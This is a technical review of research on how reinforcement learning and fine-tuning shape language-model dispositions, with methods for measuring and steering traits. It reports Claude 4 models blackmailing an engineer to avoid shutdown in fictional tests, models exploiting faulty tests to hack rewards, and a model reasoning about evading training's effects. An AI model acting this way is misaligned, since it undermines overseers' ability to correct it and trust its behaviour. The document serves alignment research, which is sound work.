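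A second language model scored each answer for harmful exploitation. The main measure was how much higher this score was for gameable users than for the others, which separates targeted exploitation from a general change in behaviour. The table gives the rank correlation between this difference and two properties of the models. The sycophancy score comes from an existing benchmark and is higher for models that are less inclined to agree with users, so a negative correlation means that the benchmark predicted the risk correctly.

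| Environment | Correlation with model size | Correlation with sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Life coaching for people with problems such as substance abuse | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| General advice on trying something harmful | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models were safer in the coaching environment but more exploitative in the other two. To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice environment more like the coaching one. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between model size and exploitation. The correlations came close to those in the coaching environment only after they had also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they also pick up subtle signs that a user wants approval.

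In the coaching environment, safety training apparently protected the larger models by making harmful answers less likely, so RL had fewer of them to reinforce. Size was not the reason, since two 7-billion-parameter models without chat or safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Models could also increase their reward harmlessly by asking questions, which simulated users in both advice environments liked.

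Each run was very small, with 3,000 rollouts (300 steps, two prompts per step and five rollouts per prompt), about half of them for gameable users. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would have had a 14% chance of appearing at least once in those 1,500 rollouts. The protection might therefore fail in a longer run.

Eshuijs and colleagues also report that the starting models' answers didn't predict which models would become exploitative. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models all began with no measurable exploitation. The 4-billion model still showed none for the first half of the run, then became more exploitative than the two smallest models.

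Their check used 100 samples per model and environment, which may be too few. An exploit absent from 100 samples could still have a rate of 3%, which would produce about 44 appearances in the 1,500 rollouts. The late rise in exploitation by the 4-billion model also resembles the growth of a trait from a very low rate. The comparison is rough because exploitation was scored on a scale rather than counted, but larger samples might have revealed the risk in advance.

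Work on reasoning styles also suggests that RL mostly builds on what the starting model contains. *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that RL amplifies answer formats from pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL can match different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data, rather than settling on one strategy. In that study, choosing a better strategy sometimes improved performance more than getting better at using one. If motivations work the same way, RL could produce a kludge, with a different motivation for each kind of task.

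In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (June 2026), Google DeepMind attributes its models' safety properties to SFT. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the term *pre-RL alignment checkpoint* for the alignment-related properties a model has from pretraining and SFT when heavy RL begins. Measuring trait rates at that point takes little compute compared with the RL run and provides a baseline for every later measurement.

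### Runs that drift apart

Two studies of runs with different seeds show that the starting model doesn't fully determine which dispositions a run leaves behind. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen chat model 60 times, mostly on questions about the model itself and moral dilemmas. The model rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and this rating was the reward. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Half used one wording of the rating request, and half used another.

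Every run turned out somewhat differently. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen and denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions claimed to be another company's model or a guardian angel, and many claimed to be conscious or have feelings. Others wrote strings of hyphenated words or declared that their answer deserved full marks. Part of the apparent change in beliefs came from models that had started to answer "yes" to almost everything, so Zhong also gives results without them.

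Zhong calls this a toy project. Its reward also changes with the model, so a small difference in preferences can reinforce itself, which a fixed scoring program would prevent. The results therefore probably vary much more between seeds than they would in ordinary runs.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) found that runs diverged even with a fixed reward. *Language drift* is when a model's reasoning departs from normal human language, for example because familiar words take on new meanings. They trained three small models on grade-school maths, with five RLVR runs and five SFT runs per model.

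They measured drift by how well other models could guess the trained model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning, without seeing the question. In one test, the guessing models were three ordinary chat models. In the other, they were models from the remaining four runs of the same method. The table compares RLVR with SFT at similar accuracy, and negative values mean that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

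| Model | Accuracy before / after RLVR | Legibility for chat models | Legibility for sister runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 8% / 23% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 1B | 3% / 12% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61% / 79% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The starting accuracy counts a problem as solved if either the model's first or last answer was correct, because untrained models kept writing new questions and answering them. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow, even for models from other runs of the same training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour, and that each run drifts in its own direction.

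The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one dataset and three models. The task was familiar only to Qwen, which also differs from the others in its pretraining. Llama and Gemma still got most problems wrong after training, and confused reasoning is hard to follow even in normal language. A better test would give the same model a familiar task and a new one.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that RLVR allows unlimited drift, because the reward depends only on the final answer, whereas drift under SFT on a fixed dataset has an upper limit. Under a further theorem, any limit on drift lowers the highest reachable reward. This is less of a problem for developers than it sounds, because drift in the theorem includes growing certainty about the final answer, which can become infinite even if the reasoning stays the same. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be negligible.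 Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested the theorem in experiments.

The divergence between runs is the more practical result for anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning. A monitor that interprets one run's reasoning accurately may be less accurate on another run, even with the same data and reward.

### Tracking trait rates across checkpoints

It is convenient to measure trait rates from training rollouts, but their prompts and sampling settings can change during the run. A separate test with fixed prompts makes checkpoints comparable. Zhong had each model answer 62 held-out prompts every 50 steps. This is useful for common traits, but with one answer per prompt, a trait that appears in 1% of answers would not show up in the test 54% of the time.

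A more sensitive version has these steps.

1. Define the trait before training, and test the detector on examples that people have labelled.
2. Choose some prompts that resemble the training tasks and others that differ from them. Both sets should give the model an opportunity to show the trait.
3. Include matched prompts on which the trait brings no advantage, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with their non-gameable users.
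4. Sample every checkpoint, including the starting model, at temperature 1 without top-p.
5. Store the answers, so that a later detector can look for traits that nobody thought of at the start.

An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% rate and a 2% rate requires about 2,300 independent answers per checkpoint. Answers to the same prompt are not fully independent, so a narrow set of prompts requires more answers. Where possible, the test should cover at least three seeds, because a trait that appears in one run may not appear in another.

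Detector errors need correcting when the trait is rare. If the detector flags a share $o$ of answers, catches a share $s$ of true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the estimated rate is

$$q = \frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

With a flag rate of 1.2%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the estimated share of true cases is only 0.22%. A small change in the false-alarm rate would change that estimate a lot.

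Plotting a trait's log-odds as well as its rate makes early growth easier to see. Under constant selection the log-odds follow a straight line, so growth from 0.02% to 0.15% is as visible as growth from 7.5% to 37%. If the line bends, the trait's reward advantage has changed or something other than selection is affecting the trait.

That reward advantage can be estimated from the training rollouts. For each prompt that has rollouts both with and without the trait, it is the average reward of those with the trait minus the average reward of those without. If the difference is positive while the trait is still rare, there is time to fix the scorer before the trait spreads. The estimate will be noisy at first because there are few examples of the trait. In the example run, a hack that occurs once in 5,000 rollouts appears in about one update in five. If a trait spreads although its reward advantage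 is near zero, likely causes include transfer from other prompts, a KL penalty or chance.

Showing a trait more often on the training tasks doesn't yet establish a disposition. If the trait stays absent from responses to the other prompts, the model may have learned a narrow habit, or the test may be too small or too unlike the situations that trigger the trait. Tests like the one by Højmark and colleagues give stronger evidence because they use cases where two motivations would lead to different answers.

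### Does staleness change dispositions?

None of these studies varied staleness and measured the resulting dispositions. Eshuijs and colleagues write that off-policy training bypasses the protection from safety training, but they trained only with GRPO on each model's own answers. Their argument also concerns training on text that the model would rarely write, such as SFT examples. Rollouts from the same model a few updates earlier are much less off-policy than that.

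The simple selection formula suggests that old samples could slow the spread of a new trait, because the training data contains fewer examples of it, and hide how far it has spread. If a hack's rate grows by 5% per update, the hack appears in rollouts from 16 updates ago at less than half its current rate. At a lag of 64 updates, the current rate is about 23 times the rate in the rollouts. Importance weighting would correct the slowdown on average, with the usual noise, but a dashboard that counts unweighted rollouts would still be out of date. Measuring the rate on fresh samples from the current checkpoint avoids this.

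Other effects of staleness are harder to predict. It increases the number of clipped tokens, which might suppress rare behaviour, and strong corrections for staleness can remove the most unusual rollouts. An experiment could settle much of this by training the same starting model at lags of 0, 8 and 64, with a known hack available, equal numbers of rollouts and at least five seeds per lag. It should compare trait rates after equal numbers of updates and also at equal reward, since slower learning alone would make the stale runs look safer.

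## Steering dispositions by choosing what is sampled

In the simple selection formula, a trait with rate $q$ spreads in proportion to $q(1-q)(r_1-r_0)$. A developer can therefore steer the trait by changing how often it appears in the rollouts ($q$) or how much better it scores than the alternative ($r_1-r_0$).

### Making the wanted conduct common before RL

Suppose that in only 0.1% of rollouts, an agent asks before deleting a user's files. Then only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain an example of asking, so RL seldom reinforces the habit even if the reward is perfect. If SFT raises the rate to 5%, 56% of groups contain one.

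*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) shows that SFT examples can give a model reasoning habits, such as checking results and backtracking, that help it improve during RL. On Countdown, a small Llama model gained much less from RL than a Qwen model that already had these habits, but it caught up when it was first fine-tuned on examples of them. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as examples with correct ones, so the habits mattered more than correct answers.

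Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied ethical conduct in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their safety training had consisted mostly of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore acted like the AIs portrayed in their pretraining text. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

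They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Supervised training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but sampled with extra instructions about ethics | 3% |
| A larger version of that set, 85 million tokens | 1% |
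| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

All the scenario answers in these datasets resisted the temptation, so resistance alone can't explain the large differences. The extra instructions led the model to discuss its ethical reasons, whereas many of the ordinary answers ignored the chance to misbehave. In the advice set, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

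Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from the training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Of the experimental models, the one trained on the advice set, which resembled the test much less, had the best overall audit result.

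Training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a test with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of document training lasted through RL in environments that target harmlessness. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

Early training can also change what later training teaches. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could adopt different values depending on which documents they had seen.

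Supervised data can also introduce unwanted traits, and removing the obvious examples may not help. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that filtering SFT data often works badly, even though Google DeepMind had traced Gemini's safety properties largely to SFT. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both blackmail and confusion about the date, while dropping the prompts did not. A developer who uses another model's answers should therefore measure that model's traits first.

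### Choosing situations in which conduct affects the score

A reward can favour good behaviour over bad only if both occur in the samples and score differently. A maths checker that grades only the final answer gives the same reward to a model that admits a gap in its proof and to one that hides the gap.

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported an attempt at OpenAI to build situations that do separate the two, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The conversations involved conflicting interests or uncertain facts, so that neither a refusal nor generic helpfulness would be enough. Each had its own scoring criteria.

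These conversations made up 5% of one model's RL training, and standard data made up the other 95%. A baseline was trained with the same compute on standard data alone. In one evaluation, a student has lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes. The baseline suggested including typical values labelled as illustrative, while the model trained partly on these conversations advised handing in an incomplete but honest report.

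| Trait training | Evaluations | Improved | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | All | 44 of 53 | 9.1 |
| All domains | Only those based on real user data | 14 of 16 | 3.6 |
| Health only | Outside health | 17 of 19 | 11.3 |

Training only on health conversations raised the score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks from 0.136 to 0.400, which is the strongest evidence that the conduct carried over to other kinds of tasks.

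A control run shows that the situations alone weren't enough. It used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It produced no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven.

Part of the gain came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain the whole gain, because the trait-trained model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when neither model refused.

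The gain on real user data is a reason for caution because it is only about a third of the gain on the other 37 evaluations, which is about 11.5 points when calculated from the reported averages. The error bars cover only the choice of evaluation samples, so they don't measure how much another training seed would change the result. The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. That could be a real benefit of more careful work, or a sign that the two runs differed for reasons unrelated to the traits.

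In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 GRPO steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 51,200 rollouts in all. The model improved on held-out domains and alignment benchmarks and became more resistant to prompts asking it to play a harmful character.

Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results with the other models they tried, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suggest that their synthetic data was not good enough to improve these models, and that newer models had less room to improve. The selection formula is consistent with the second explanation. If a model already behaves well in 95% of rollouts, $q(1-q)$ is 0.048, about a fifth of its value at 50%. Measuring how much the scores vary within each group before training would show whether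 a given model can still learn from a set of conversations.

Varying the context around requests can help even when the requests stay the same. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to chat environments for safety training. The tools were never useful for the task, but behaviour in the agentic tests improved noticeably faster.

### Inoculation prompting

When good and bad behavior appear together in the training data, a developer can change the prompt instead. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait during training and removes the instruction afterwards.

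In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary SFT taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model still often wrote in capitals after training, but in English.

They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behavior. For a softmax policy, SFT on an answer with probability $p$ raises its logit in proportion to $1-p$. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 95%, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

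A two-stage experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

The method also reduced *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention the fault did not have this effect. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), found the method effective in four settings. The prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before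 training were better at reducing it afterwards, so developers can choose between prompts without training a model with each one.

That check matters because prompts often fail to elicit the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that they often failed in most of its tests of emergent misalignment, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests.

In SFT, the answers are fixed, so the instruction changes only how the model learns from them. In RL, the instruction is usually in the sampling prompt too, which makes the unwanted behaviour more common in the rollouts. If the instruction raises the rate of a rewarded hack from 0.1% to 50%, the selection pressure on it grows about 250 times. The developer is betting that the model will learn to hack only when the instruction is present.

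This worked in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where two Qwen models exploited a faulty test in nearly 100% of attempts with the training instruction and almost never without it. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in RL, though Anthropic has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that inoculation prompts made models explore risky advice earlier in RL. Some seeds of the same model began to misbehave several hundred steps after others, and some never did. A short test with one seed could therefore make an inoculation prompt look much safer or more dangerous than it is.

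The trait may also return under prompts not intended as triggers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Such training reduces misbehaviour in standard tests, but the model still misbehaved under other system prompts, including a benign one. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave inoculated models the prompt "You write insecure code", which does not ask for wider misconduct. Inoculated models therefore need testing under many system prompts, especially ones that resemble the training instruction.

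Two variants are meant to make accidental triggers less likely. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* uses a newly learned word as the instruction, and *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with a small set of frozen extra weights, which users can't enter in a prompt. Conveying the instruction's message through documents seems less promising, because *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against misalignment from reward hacking.

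### Recontextualization and importance weights

*Recontextualization* samples answers under one prompt and trains the model as if it had written them under another. The sampling prompt might include an instruction not to special-case the tests, which the training prompt omits. The aim is for the model to behave well without the instruction.

Kutasov and colleagues did this in a supervised form when they removed the ethics instructions before training. Misbehaviour fell further when they trained on highly aligned answers preceded by an instruction telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a similar idea, labelling training examples by the kind of evaluation behind them so that the model associates weak feedback with its label.

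Recontextualization is deliberately off-policy because it relies on samples that differ from what the model would have written under the learning prompt. Importance weighting would undo this, just as it removes the benefit of hints on hard tasks.

Suppose a model hacks the tests in 40% of rollouts under the learning prompt and 5% under the sampling prompt. A hack always passes, and an honest attempt passes half the time. Exact importance weighting gives each hack a weight of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 and each honest attempt a weight of 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63, so hacks make up 40% of the weighted data, as they would under the learning prompt. The table shows the average gradient on the hack's logit when the policy is treated as a choice between a hack and an honest attempt.

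| Training method | Push on the hack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL with the learning prompt | +0.120 |
| RL on recontextualized rollouts, with exact importance weights | +0.120 |
| RL on recontextualized rollouts, without importance weights | +0.024 |
| SFT on recontextualized rollouts | −0.350 |

Leaving out the weights makes the hack spread a fifth as fast in this example, but it spreads anyway because hacks still earn more reward. SFT reduces the hack because it trains the model to imitate the sampled mixture, in which hacks are rarer. So recontextualization can slow the spread of a hack in RL with a faulty reward, but a lasting reduction requires a better reward or some imitation of the good answers.

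As with hints, a trainer hides the mismatch if it computes both the old and new probabilities under the learning prompt, so the logs should record both the sampling prompt and the learning prompt.

### Grading the model's own tokens

In on-policy distillation, a teacher grades every token of the student's own answers, which gives more precise feedback than one reward for the whole answer. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's answers. If that student makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it soon reaches situations its training didn't cover. On-policy training includes such mistakes because the student learns from its own answers.

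The training objective is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is the log of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's, averaged over the tokens the student generates. The feedback on each token is the negative of this log ratio. If the student begins a false claim with a token to which it gives a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives 0.01, the feedback on that token is $\ln(0.01/0.60)$, or −4.1. A routine token to which the student gives 0.90 and the teacher 0.95 gets +0.05, so the correction falls mostly on the false claim.

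Lu also used the method to recover assistant behaviour that training on new knowledge had weakened. The method suits cases where a model with the wanted disposition already exists. Because the teacher's dispositions become part of the training signal, Engels and Nanda's findings about teachers in SFT are a reason to audit the teacher here too.

More detailed feedback doesn't remove the need for exploration. Suppose the student must choose between two tokens and gives the good one a probability of 0.001, while the teacher gives it 0.5. The average push on the good token's logit is 0.0010 with RL that rewards only that token, 0.0069 with on-policy distillation, and 0.499 with SFT on the teacher's samples. On-policy distillation pushes about seven times as hard as RL, but only about 1/72 as hard as SFT. For behavior the student very rarely samples, a little SFT on the teacher's answers should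 come first.

The student's rollouts also determine which situations the teacher can grade. If the training prompts never give the student access to someone's private messages, the teacher's good judgement about how to handle them has no direct effect.

### How far conduct carries over

All these methods rely on conduct learned in training carrying over to new situations. The health-only run and the advice dataset support this assumption. Direct training on the test scenarios is a clear counterexample, since it improved the measured behaviour but not the results of the separate audits.

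Carry-over also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tunes Qwen and GPT-OSS models to use some of the 26 kinds of exploit in a set of coding problems, then tests them on others. The Qwen models used the new exploits more only when explicitly asked to, while the GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

Samyani and Jozdien's replication worked best on a model from the same GPT-OSS family. Perhaps some models generalise good and bad conduct more readily than others, but two experiments with different methods are thin evidence for this. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises an attempt by Black and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce Anthropic's reward-hacking study with Olmo and GPT-OSS models. The models learned to hack consistently, but wider misalignment did not appear reliably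 across models or runs, which complicates this explanation.

Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for a common tendency by comparing the scores of OpenAI models on many alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, so the evaluations have something in common, but a model's score on one only weakly predicts its score on another. Their own trait score had a higher average correlation with the other evaluations, 0.25.

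A developer can test whether a trained disposition carries over to new situations by excluding whole kinds of situation from training. Holding back a few prompts from each kind is a much weaker test, because the model may learn rules that apply only to the kinds it trained on. The excluded situations should differ from the training situations in domain, tools and form of temptation, and the developer should not use them to choose between training methods.

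### Penalising behaviour that never appears

A penalty affects training only if some rollouts contain the penalised behaviour. If two runs use the same seed and reproducible software, and differ only in that one penalises blackmail, then as long as no rollout contains blackmail, the rewards and updates are the same in both runs and the final models are identical. Training on other things may make blackmail more or less likely, but the penalty doesn't contribute to that change.

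A larger penalty doesn't help, because it doesn't make the behaviour more likely to appear. And when one rollout in a group shows the behaviour and the others all score the same, a penalty of 100 has no more effect than a penalty of 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

More commonly, training lacks situations that would elicit the bad behaviour, as happened in Claude 4's safety training. Chats without tools offer little opportunity to blackmail an engineer, so even a perfect scorer would have had almost nothing to penalise. Developers can address this by building situations likely to elicit the behaviour and checking that it occurs. If it still doesn't, SFT on examples of good conduct with clear reasons can shape the model's behaviour without needing a sampled failure.

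A model may therefore have a disposition even if the log records no penalties for it. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered during RL how its actions might shape later models. In some cases it then avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it went ahead anyway. A model that reasons this way may behave differently in training than it would elsewhere.

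### A checklist for judging a run

1. **Sampled rollouts.** Look for stored answers with their prompts, sampling settings and model versions. Count how many contain each wanted or unwanted trait, and how many groups contain both good and bad conduct with different scores. If the sampling and learning prompts differ, check whether the trainer corrects for it and whether it should.

2. **Filtered data.** List every rule that removed prompts, rollouts or SFT examples, and find out which model wrote the examples that remained. Measure trait rates before filtering. If a hack that always passes reaches 95% of rollouts, 44% of groups of 16 contain nothing else. Dynamic sampling discards all of them, so the remaining batch makes the hack look rarer than it is.

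3. **Measured traits.** Compare the starting model with several checkpoints and, if possible, several seeds. Use different system prompts, including ones that resemble any inoculation instruction. Report refusals separately, and check whether the developer chose the training data to resemble the evaluations.

4. **Absent situations.** Compare the training situations with the ones the model will meet in use, such as new tools, longer tasks, access to private data or a conflict between its instructions and someone's interests. For each gap, find out whether a separate test covers it. Where neither training nor testing does, the disposition is unknown, however high the reward.
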